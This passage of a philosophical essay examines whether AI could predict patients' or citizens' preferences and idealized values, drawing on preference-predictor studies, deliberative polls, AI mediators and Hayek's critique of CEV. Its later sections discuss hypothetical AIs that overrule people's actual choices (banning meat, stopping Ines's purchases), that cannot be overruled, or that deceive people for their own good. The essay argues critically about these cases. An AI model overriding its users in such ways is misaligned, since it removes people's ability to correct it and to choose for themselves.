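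Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished their own prototype when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). As evidence that it could work, they cite the simulations that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that a similar accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people gave the same answers when asked again. In the latest version of that study, the interview simulations matched 69% of actual answers, close to the relatives' 68%, though the questions were different. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that language models can predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it remains unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ, which a personalized predictor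 would have to do.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if S once wrote about tube feeding, a model is unnecessary because her family can read what she wrote in its original context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model can only produce something that sounds plausible. This argument leaves out what is probably the usual case, in which thousands of messages each contain a slight hint. A model might be able to read and weigh them all, which no relative could do.

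The first half of the dilemma is still a good reason for the model to cite the messages behind its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that cites an email in which a man says he would never want to live like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The man's family could then judge how seriously he meant it.

### The patient's reasons and the patient's family

Critics of predictors based on group statistics argue that respecting patients means basing decisions on the patients' own reasons. S's age and sex may help predict what she would want, but she would hardly give them as her reasons. The Swiss models are open to this objection because, according to Code & Cure, demographic facts influenced their predictions more than people's stated values did.

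Earp and colleagues reply that doctors can respect S's wishes by acting on what a relative correctly remembers she wanted, even if the relative doesn't know why. But the relative would have heard this from S herself, so the reply supports a model trained on her own words more than one that relies on her age. Even the personalized model might default to views common in its general training data, as many digital twins seem to do. However, the objection is the moral one that a correct prediction may not be enough, so it gives no reason to think the prediction is wrong.

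Many patients also care who decides for them. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still put their family's involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. Most people may therefore want their family to decide mainly because they expect their relatives to decide correctly. For about one in five, a more accurate prediction would not adequately replace the family's involvement.

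In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave the final decision to people. They also hope the predictor could identify whom the patient would want to make that decision. But the family would then be using the model's own output to judge how much to rely on it.

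### Wishes that change with illness

Even if a model correctly predicts what S wanted when she was healthy, she might want something else once she is ill. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients at least twice about their goals, treatment preferences or preferred place of death. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answer at least once. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to change their preferred place of death to home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to preferring aggressive treatment.

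These figures probably exaggerate how many patients permanently changed their minds, because the review counted anyone who changed their answer even once. Suppose every patient has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. With two interviews, 18% of patients would appear to have changed. With seven, the most in any of the studies, 52% would. Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more interviews, but both inconsistent answers and real fluctuations in preferences would produce this pattern. To distinguish between them, researchers would need the kind of analysis Kiley and Vaisey applied to political attitudes.

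Some of a patient's priorities are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020) followed frail older people for 24 weeks. How much they valued being comfortable was stable for 86% of them, but how much they valued living longer was stable for only 61%. Decisions about life support often depend on how much a patient wants to live longer.

Even temporary changes in a patient's wishes matter, because doctors have to act on a particular day. If a woman refuses a ventilator on Monday and wants one on Thursday, a model that correctly predicts her usual view will be wrong on Thursday, and someone has to decide which view should count. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions as they arise instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. This is sensible for patients who can still take part, but S cannot, so someone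 would have to choose between the view she held when healthy and the one she might have formed after living with her condition.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would actually have decided otherwise. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused intravenous drugs that fit those values. This moves the target from present answers toward idealized preferences. But the Swiss test scored models against the answers people gave, so a model would lose points for predicting what the person would choose without the fear instead of predicting the refusal.

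A better test is hard to design. Patients may have left no record of their wishes and may never recover, and those who do recover may answer differently because the illness has changed them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a plan to test predictions with data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital, but the researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. Survivors are a biased sample because patients who die after doctors wrongly withhold treatment cannot report the mistake.

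Earp and colleagues suggest comparing relatives and predictors on imaginary situations and, where possible, asking patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide and again after they recover. If a predictor did better than relatives, that could be a good reason to use it for S, since someone has to decide for her. Better results would not show how often the predictor is right about patients in her condition. If healthy people misjudge what life with a severe illness is like, a model trained on their answers will reproduce the mistake. An AI that computed idealized preferences would have the same problem, and it would be harder to excuse because most of the people the AI acted for would be awake and able to answer questions.

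People can also check a prediction before they fall ill. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the predictor could draft an advance directive for someone to approve or edit. S might have crossed out a wrong statement about tube feeding, and her corrections would have shown how accurately the model predicted her wishes. But she might also have accepted the statement, as many people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted and defended opinions they had never expressed.

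## Deliberation experiments as a test of idealized preferences

The older Swiss adults who overestimated how often resuscitation works might have answered differently after learning the odds and discussing them with people who disagreed. Organized deliberation gives people this chance, mostly on political questions. Participants learn more, think longer and listen to others, though they do not meet Yudkowsky's conditions, so researchers can observe a small version of the extrapolation he imagined. Some people want such exercises to guide AI. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose measuring a "will of humanity", made up of everyone's deliberate judgments about possible futures, and aligning the most powerful AI systems with it.

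### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give them briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, to discuss the arguments in small moderated groups and question panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original survey again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to agree.

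*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. The poll brought together 523 registered voters to consider 47 proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times without deliberating.

Some opinions changed a lot. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. On 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties, Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together or ended up on the same side, while the control group hardly changed. On average, participants moved left in four policy areas and right on the economy, which is some evidence that the briefing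 did not simply favor one party.

People's answers before the weekend were therefore a poor guide to some of their answers three days later, but the changes may still have been predictable. Democrats worried about the cost of several economic proposals and about the national debt. Some of them may have applied values they already held to facts they had not considered before, and an AI with information about both might have predicted the fall in support.

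### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a liberal-to-conservative score. Participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with changes in the control group. But shortly before that fall's presidential election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, versus 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

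Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' return to their earlier opinions does not undermine a deliberative poll. They say the poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that people later forget details and go back to their usual news and friends. This is a good defense if a government wants advice, but someone looking for idealized preferences still has to decide which answer to trust. If a Republican changed back because he forgot what he had learned about refugees, his answer in Dallas is probably closer to what he would want if he "knew more". If he remembered it all and decided that he had just gone along with a friendly group, his answer in July is the better guide.

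Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by asking for his opinion again. They could remind some participants of the arguments before the later survey and see whether those participants went back to the answers they gave in Dallas.

### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a much shorter process run by an AI. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

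About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to select statements to show the group. The members rank these and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised statements, which the members also rank. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

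The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were not professionals. Agreement within each group, measured as the difference between the percentages of members for and against a position, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

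People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement, so exposure to other views was not enough. An AI may not be necessary either, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. The machine also predicts only which statement members will endorse now, not how the discussion will change their minds.

### Whether groups end in the same place

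If what people want on reflection is a fact about them, separate groups that consider the same question well should reach similar conclusions. Tessler and colleagues came close to testing this in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, without expert testimony. Opinion moved in a shared direction on five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, and opinions on Brexit did not change.

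A shared direction is encouraging, but groups can move the same way and still end up far apart. Small groups also differ by chance. If 75% of people support something, about one in ten randomly chosen groups of five will have a majority against it, even if discussion changes nobody's mind. To show that discussion leads groups to different conclusions, researchers would have to find more variation than chance would produce. All the groups used the same AI mediator. Groups whose statements leaned toward a position were not significantly more likely to move toward it, but comparing several mediators would be a stronger test of the mediator's influence.

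The Dallas groups do not settle the question either, because they all used the same briefing and heard the same experts. The sample also included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the discussions about whether to send them home. Some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, but people might have reached different conclusions if they had talked to the immigrants themselves.

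There is good evidence that people's views after deliberation depend on whom they deliberate with. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with one another, and had people from conservative Colorado Springs do the same. Afterward, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their private answers. Sunstein's explanation is that like-minded people hear mostly one side's arguments and adjust their views to fit in. In Dallas, where groups were mixed and moderators covered both sides, the parties usually moved closer together.

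Designers could reasonably exclude one-sided discussions, just as they would exclude brainwashing, but they would still need to know whether different balanced procedures produce similar results. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx 2026) compared four deliberative polls with one-on-one chatbot conversations. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models, either about subjects covering 65 proposals from these polls or, as a control, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

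Across the proposals, the average changes in opinion after these conversations were positively correlated with those in the original polls. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, and the choice of AI model made little difference. Very different procedures can therefore move average opinion in similar directions, perhaps because people hear many of the same arguments. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the chatbots did not, so the two procedures could lead to different conclusions about where the parties would agree on reflection.

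### Simulating a deliberation in advance

One could try to predict these changes with a standard mathematical model in which people repeatedly move toward the average of the opinions around them until they agree. But according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), many such models cannot explain how deliberation mixes people's opinions. For example, a person who starts out more opposed than her neighbor may finish more in favor than the neighbor. Simple averaging would not predict this if both gave the same weight to everyone's views.

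*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against the deliberative poll that South Korea used in 2017 to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the poll's first survey. The simulated citizens answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six.

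Among real panel members who chose a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction. This rose to 59.3% after they received information and was 59.2% after the final three-day session. In the six language models' simulations, final support for resuming ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, so all of them predicted a majority for stopping. Assuming that the first survey's result would not change would have produced an error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best simulation. The models did no better when the researchers disguised the plant's name.

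A forecast of no change did well partly because these percentages leave out undecided people. According to the South Korean committee's own results, about 36% of the panel was undecided in the first survey and about 3% in the last. Many people therefore formed an opinion without much changing the balance between the sides. Predicting that balance is much easier than predicting which side a particular undecided person will choose, and an AI acting for that person would need to predict their choice.

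The simulated citizens changed their minds, but often not because of one another. When each one saw only its own earlier remarks, the final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine percentage points. The researchers also showed the citizens an argument against their position and varied its stated source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when told it was their own earlier statement. In every model, fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. This is a serious defect in a simulation meant to show how people would influence one another.

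In a separate experiment on other policy questions, simulated groups reached similar positions on six of seven questions, whether their members had started on one side, on the other, or evenly divided. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion was outside the range where the groups finished. An extrapolating AI that reran such a simulation many times could mistake agreement caused by the language model's leanings for what people would conclude, and the results would vary too little to show that it should wait.

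This was still a weak test of what AI could do. The models had only five facts about each person, far less information than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and their simulated debates were much thinner than the real sessions. They could compare only the overall results because individual answers from the later surveys were unavailable.

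### Representatives for absent people

Other researchers have built AI representatives that take part in a deliberation for someone who is absent. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 1,828 participants in mediated discussions like those of the Habermas Machine, and tested them on 462 others. Each person had written an opinion, and the model wrote the criticism of the draft statement in that person's place. In one example, the real participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, and the larger trained model's criticism included the same concern.

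When these models replaced every member's criticism, the final statements were about as acceptable to the group as the originals. However, this acceptability was estimated by another AI model rather than rated by the participants. The representatives also started from opinions that people had just written, so they needed to apply a known view to a draft rather than predict a new view.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join debates without them. Opinions were more alike when the agents relied on stored information about their users (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than when they had interviewed them about the topic (0.649, based on only 33 opinions). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive.

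Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and colleagues also point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences, and people are mostly absent from this one. Even an agent that stated its user's current view perfectly would not show what she would have thought after hearing the other participants.

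### A test with sealed forecasts

A better experiment would test predictions about individuals and agreement between groups at the same time:

1. Researchers interview a large sample and survey everyone twice before the deliberation, to see how much their answers vary anyway.
2. An AI uses this information to predict each person's answers after deliberating, with odds for each possible answer. It makes separate predictions for each briefing and moderator the person might get. An outside body keeps the predictions sealed so that participants cannot react to them.
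3. The researchers assign people at random to many separate groups or to a control group. Some groups receive the arguments in a different order, or have different moderators, experts or company.
4. Everyone answers again at the end and several months later, and the researchers open the forecasts.

The AI would have to do better than a forecast that nobody's answers will change. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, the no-change forecast misses people's final answers by 2.0 points on average and the AI misses by 1.6. If the control group's answers differ by 1.2 points between surveys, the AI's error is halfway between that of the no-change forecast and people's ordinary inconsistency. The researchers should also compare the AI with a forecast that moves everyone by the average change in earlier groups, because it could beat the no-change forecast just by predicting the direction in which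 most people move. The main score should include everyone, because the no-change forecast would always be wrong if only people who changed were scored.

If balanced groups reached similar conclusions and the AI predicted individuals well, that would be evidence for modest extrapolation. If the groups agreed but the AI predicted poorly, it would lack some knowledge or skill that better data or models might supply. If the groups reached different conclusions depending on the briefing or the other participants, the AI might predict every result correctly without being able to determine which one showed what people want. The experiment could measure this dependence only as an average across people, because each person can deliberate on a question for the first time only once.

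### A weekend and a lifetime

Success in such an experiment would not show that an AI could predict fifty years of growing up. Participants in Dallas spent a weekend with arguments that experts already knew, so the AI could predict their reactions without discovering anything itself. Failure would be more informative, because we would have little reason to trust an AI's predictions about fifty years if it could not predict the effects of a weekend. Longer reflection could still be easier to predict if people's views eventually converge.

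A correct forecast also wouldn't show whether deliberation had improved anyone's judgment. After about two thirds of the discussions with the Habermas Machine, participants said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But people in the choice-blindness experiments also defended opinions they had never held. It would be better evidence if participants had corrected factual mistakes and could explain the arguments on both sides. Researchers could also show them that another group, with an equally balanced briefing, had reached the opposite conclusion, and ask whether they still stood by their own.

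## Whether computing people's values repeats the planners' error

Even if an AI passed the test with sealed forecasts, someone would still have to decide what it may do with its predictions. Hayek argued that planners lacked the facts they needed, a problem that better predictions would help with. But he also accused them of expecting too much of reason, an error he called constructivist rationalism.

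In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes in the 1970s, Hayek defined constructivism as the belief that all social institutions are, and ought to be, the product of deliberate design. He thought the historical claim was false, because language, money and much of the law grew out of habits that nobody planned. He also thought the belief was a bad guide to action, because a society that kept only what it had designed would lose the use of knowledge that nobody can state. In his essay *The Errors of Constructivism* (1978), he reduced the belief to the innocent-sounding claim that because people made their institutions, they must be able to change them at will to satisfy their wishes.

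Hayek traced the error to René Descartes, who refused to accept anything he could not derive from clear premises. Descartes did not apply this standard to morals, but some of his followers did, and dismissed as superstition any customs they could not justify. Hayek's modern example is the economist John Maynard Keynes, who recalled in 1938 that he and his friends had once denied any duty to obey general rules and claimed the right to judge every case on its merits.

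In "Kinds of Rationalism" (1965), Hayek rejected constructivism in favor of a critical rationalism that recognizes the limits of reason. According to ISI's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, he thought reason could expose contradictions and conflicts between values, but could not supply people's ends by itself. CEV is similar in that it starts from what people already want and corrects their mistakes. Whether it is constructivist therefore depends on who makes the corrections and what happens afterward.

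### A mind shaped by what it judges

Hayek thought constructivists imagined a fully formed mind that stood outside society and then invented its institutions. He thought mind and culture developed together. Children who cannot state the rules of grammar still produce correct sentences they have never heard, and Hayek believed people learn manners and morals in much the same way. What a person learns this way affects what she notices and which reasons seem good to her, so she judges her culture largely by standards she got from it.

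This problem is different from dispersed knowledge. A sufficiently powerful AI might collect scattered facts about people's values, but any judge of those values would still be shaped by an upbringing. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Asking them for a procedure instead might not have helped, because they could have told it to work out what each man would want if he were braver. CEV's designers chose more knowledge and faster thinking, which are qualities that people like them admire.

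The cultural origin of reason does not refute CEV, though it does mean that CEV's designers cannot call their procedure neutral. In *The Idea of a Spontaneous Social Order*, Gray concludes from Hayek's account that social order cannot come from anything like rational design, because no directing intelligence produced it and the mind is itself a product of cultural evolution. This does not follow, because people can correct what they were taught, as when a girl who learned arithmetic from her teacher finds a mistake in the teacher's sums. Hayek himself allowed people to test one inherited rule against the others they accept, and to change it if it proves unjust. Extrapolation could work this way too, because it begins with values people already hold.

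Hayek also thought people often do the right thing without understanding why, so correcting their beliefs can lead them to abandon useful customs. Suppose villagers never fish in a certain bay in May because they believe its spirits need rest. A villager who "knew more" would stop believing in the spirits and might then want to fish there. If the AI did not know that the fish spawn in May, its extrapolation would discard a useful custom along with the false belief. A more capable AI might discover the spawning, but it would have to look for hidden uses before discarding customs, and it might not find them all.

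### The charge against CEV

Someone has to decide how the simulated people reflect and when they stop. Suppose Ines eats meat, and an AI simulates her learning about farming and thinking about animals. After ten simulated years she gives up meat, after thirty she eats it again, and after fifty she objects only to factory farms. The designers would decide which of these views counts as hers by choosing when to stop the simulation.

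Hayek doubted that such a process has a natural end. In a 1958 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3020* (2019), he wrote that people must keep revising their ideals in the light of experience and cannot conceive what civilization will be like even fifty years ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might extrapolate people's growing up over the same span.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek wrote that the crucial problem of politics is how to limit the popular will without placing another will above it. His solution was to hold every authority, including the majority, to general principles. If an AI overruled living people because their idealized selves would disagree with them, it would place an extrapolated will above their actual one, which is what Hayek wanted to avoid.

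In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, object to searching for a hidden goal that humankind shares. They argue that CEV treats moral disagreement as a result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. They cite a story from Yudkowsky's 2004 text in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish a superintelligence, and imagine that an atheist had built it instead. Both sides eventually accept each other's reasons for not imposing their own morality. Leibo and colleagues think that people in real societies may disagree about basic values forever, and live together because they have courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what is appropriate.

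Yudkowsky did allow for lasting disagreement, but an AI that acted only on points of agreement might leave out much of what people care about most. Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that people feel violations of their own culture's particular morality as strongly as violations of the morality all cultures share.

Their argument about reasoning is stronger. Communities differ in which arguments they accept. Many refuse to base decisions on long chains of hypotheticals, because these often lead to wrong predictions and leave room for self-serving reasoning. Fifty years of simulated reflection is a very long chain of hypotheticals, so a community with this rule could reasonably reject the result even if it were correct. Asking what its members would believe if they "thought faster" would not resolve the dispute, because they disagree with the designers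 about what counts as good thinking.

The charge also concerns how people discover mistakes. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that science and markets are valuable mainly because they keep correcting themselves as the world changes, and less for what they have produced so far. If an AI with a fixed model of the world filtered everyone's choices, people would rarely consider the options it ruled out, so they would learn less from experience, including whether the model was right.

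A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 towns each have to settle some moral question, and each has a 10% chance of settling it badly. If they decide separately, about 100 will get it wrong. If one AI decides for all of them with the same 10% chance of error, the average number of mistaken towns is still 100, but the mistake occurs either everywhere or nowhere. Now suppose a mistaken town takes ten years to learn from its neighbors, whereas a mistake made everywhere lasts a hundred years because nobody has seen an alternative. With *p* as the AI's chance of error:

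- separate decisions: 100 towns × 10 years = 1,000 town-years of error
- one decision for all: *p* × 1,000 towns × 100 years = 100,000*p* town-years of error, on average

The AI does better only if *p* is below 1%, so it would have to be more than ten times as reliable as the towns. The numbers are invented, and towns may find it harder to learn from one another about morals than about something like drainage. Even so, an AI could judge much better than people do and still leave them worse off by deciding for everyone.

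The problem is worse for a person whom the AI overrules. Suppose it stops Ines from buying meat because it predicts that she would reject meat on reflection. If she protests, the AI can reply that it expected her to protest before she had reflected. If she approves ten years later, she may have reflected, or she may just have got used to not eating meat. We can't tell from either reaction whether the forecast was right. If she had been free to choose, she could have tried both diets and looked into the farms herself, and her choices would have been some evidence against a mistaken forecast.

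### The defense

Hayek's planners impose common ends on people who do not share them. An AI following CEV would base its goals on people's own values, could reach different conclusions about each person, and would wait where people are undecided. Under the full definition of CEV, the AI would also extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so their own views about how to reflect would count. Those views might need idealizing too, but a planner who sets steel quotas does not consult them.

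Asking what people would want under other conditions is also not constructivist, just as predicting the effects of abolishing a tariff is not planning the economy. Hayek wrote that social science must be largely "a study of what is not", because its main value lies in working out what would happen if circumstances changed.

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek designed a model constitution with two elected assemblies. One makes general rules of conduct, and the other runs the government within those rules. A court decides whether a new rule is general enough to count as law. Citizens would vote for the rule-making assembly once in their lives, at about 45, and choose people of their own age to serve for fifteen years. No tradition had produced anything like this. Hayek did not want countries with well-established constitutions to adopt it, but he thought its principles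 might help new international bodies and countries without an established constitutional tradition. He wrote that government is "of necessity the product of intellectual design".

Critics have often found this inconsistent. Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, contrasts Hayek's hope of improving institutions with an evolutionary message that would make deliberate reform futile. Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, replies that the two complement each other. Servant seems to be right, because Hayek wanted a framework in which society could grow freely "without giving to anyone power to control this growth in the particular", and someone can design a framework without designing everything people do inside it.

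The lawyer Timothy Sandefur goes further in Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work*, arguing that Hayek resorted to constructivism because nobody can avoid it. Sandefur imagines walled communities that each follow their own customs, some of which include beating children or flogging sailors. Competition can weed out the worst customs only if people are free to leave. If a community forbids leaving, someone outside it has to impose that freedom. Enforcing the freedom on a community that never accepted it is constructivism, even if the freedom is itself part of an inherited tradition, as Hayek could answer.

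Sandefur also recalls how the novelist D. H. Lawrence defended the flogging of a sailor named Sam, calling it a natural event and blaming the outrage on theorists. Leibo and colleagues concede that people once considered slavery appropriate. Leaving people to their existing customs is therefore also a choice about whose values count, and that choice was bad for Sam. Trial and error is slow to correct a custom when the people it hurts can neither leave nor complain. An AI might do better by working out what the ship's officers would think of flogging if they knew what it was like.

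These arguments rebut the claim that computing idealized preferences is constructivist in itself, but they are less successful in defending an AI that acts on the results. In the same Cato Unbound debate, the legal scholar John Hasnas proposed that a constructed order is one with a final decision maker. An AI that nobody could overrule would be a final decision maker even if it had learned every value from the people it governed, while a model that made the same predictions but left the decisions to people would not be one.

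### Advice a person may ignore

Suppose the AI only tells Ines that she would probably give up meat if she knew more about farming and thought about it longer. Dispersed and tacit knowledge cause little trouble here, because she can add what the AI does not know. She may remember how ill she felt the last time she stopped eating meat, or sense that the forecast is wrong. She can also test the forecast by visiting a farm or going without meat for a month.

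Hayek's view that people form wants by looking at what others do still applies, because an AI's advice also influences what a person wants. Koralus argues that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so an AI that helps with nearly every decision may change the standards by which they judge its help.

A more powerful model would give Ines better forecasts, but she would probably also question it less. Koralus wants AI to work more like Socrates, asking questions and supporting open-ended inquiry instead of steering people toward an answer. An AI could, for example, ask Ines what she would need to learn about a farm before refusing to buy from it. She could then find out and decide, without hearing a prediction she might feel obliged to fulfill.

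Who controls the adviser matters as well. Koralus notes that a health agency may put a gruesome warning on a soda, but hardly anyone would buy an AI that showed them warnings they disliked. Personalized advice is also harder for the public to criticize. If one person sees a warning and her neighbor does not, they have no shared experience to argue about. More powerful models would make this worse by tailoring the advice more closely to each person.

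### A delegate the person can recall

Suppose Ines lets the AI do her shopping, and it stops buying meat because it thinks she would want this on reflection. She can take the job back whenever she likes. Hayek's point that knowledge goes out of date applies strongly here, because the AI may not know that her doctor has told her to eat more iron, or that her grandfather is coming to dinner and expects his usual stew. Better models and more data about her life would prevent many of these mistakes.

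Ines's right to recall the AI protects her only if she notices something is wrong. On Habermolt, where agents debated on people's behalf, few people ever changed what their agents had said. A more accurate delegate would give her less reason to check, so its remaining mistakes might last longer.

The formation claim applies too. If choosing is part of how Ines comes to care about what she eats, a delegate that chooses for her may prevent some preferences from forming. Koralus describes a similar effect with pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employers promised their workers a fixed pension, so people could sensibly give it little thought. When the pensions changed, people had to plan for themselves, and he thinks the old system had probably made them less able to. Automatic enrollment in a new plan may be good for most of them now, but it could leave them equally unprepared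 for the next change.

The delegate could give Ines practice at choosing, which greater modeling power would not. It might leave one decision in twenty to her, picked at random, and record its own choice without showing her. If there are twenty decisions a week, this gives about fifty comparisons a year. Growing disagreement would suggest that either she or the AI's model of her had changed. But the comparisons would test only whether the AI predicts her present choices. If she buys meat and the AI would not have, she still has to decide whether it was wrong about her or right about what she would want on reflection.

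### A settlement that binds everyone

Finally, suppose the AI concludes that nearly everyone would reject meat on reflection, and bans it worldwide. Greater modeling power would reduce the problem of dispersed knowledge more than any other obstacle. With enough data and computing power, the AI might identify what each person values, predict how billions of people would influence one another, and check whether they would agree after many different kinds of reflection. This would reduce *p* in the example of the towns.

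However, people could not easily find out how small *p* was, because no one would be living under another arrangement. Particular people would also have chosen the procedures the AI used to work out the agreement, using standards they had learned from their own culture. A more powerful model could show how much the result depends on those procedures, but not which procedures should count. Children who grew up under the ban would form their tastes and morals under it, so their approval would be weak evidence that the ban was right.

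A ban on meat would pass Hayek's own test for laws, since he wanted them to be general rules that apply to everyone and mostly forbid things. Yudkowsky's suggestion that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about would make such a ban even easier to adopt. A way to undo the settlement would help more than either rule. The ban could expire after twenty years unless living people renewed it, and some regions could stay out of it, so that people elsewhere could see how those regions fared and anyone could move.

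People could use these chances only if the AI told them the truth. *Position* argues that an AI should not deceive people for their own good, even if their idealized selves would approve. Someone has to design this rule and hold the AI to it, much as Hayek wanted a constitution to restrain a majority. The rule would also let Ines find out that the AI had been wrong about her.

Regions cannot opt out of some decisions. Hayek's preference for trial and error assumes that people survive the errors, and Leibo and colleagues cite him to support local experiments that can fail without endangering everyone else. If one region experimented with engineered viruses and failed, people everywhere might die before they could learn from it. The case for a rule that binds everyone is strongest for such risks, and making it requires very little extrapolation of people's values, because nearly everyone already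 wants to avoid dying in a plague. People disagree about how much money and freedom to give up for that protection, and an AI could leave them to argue about that.
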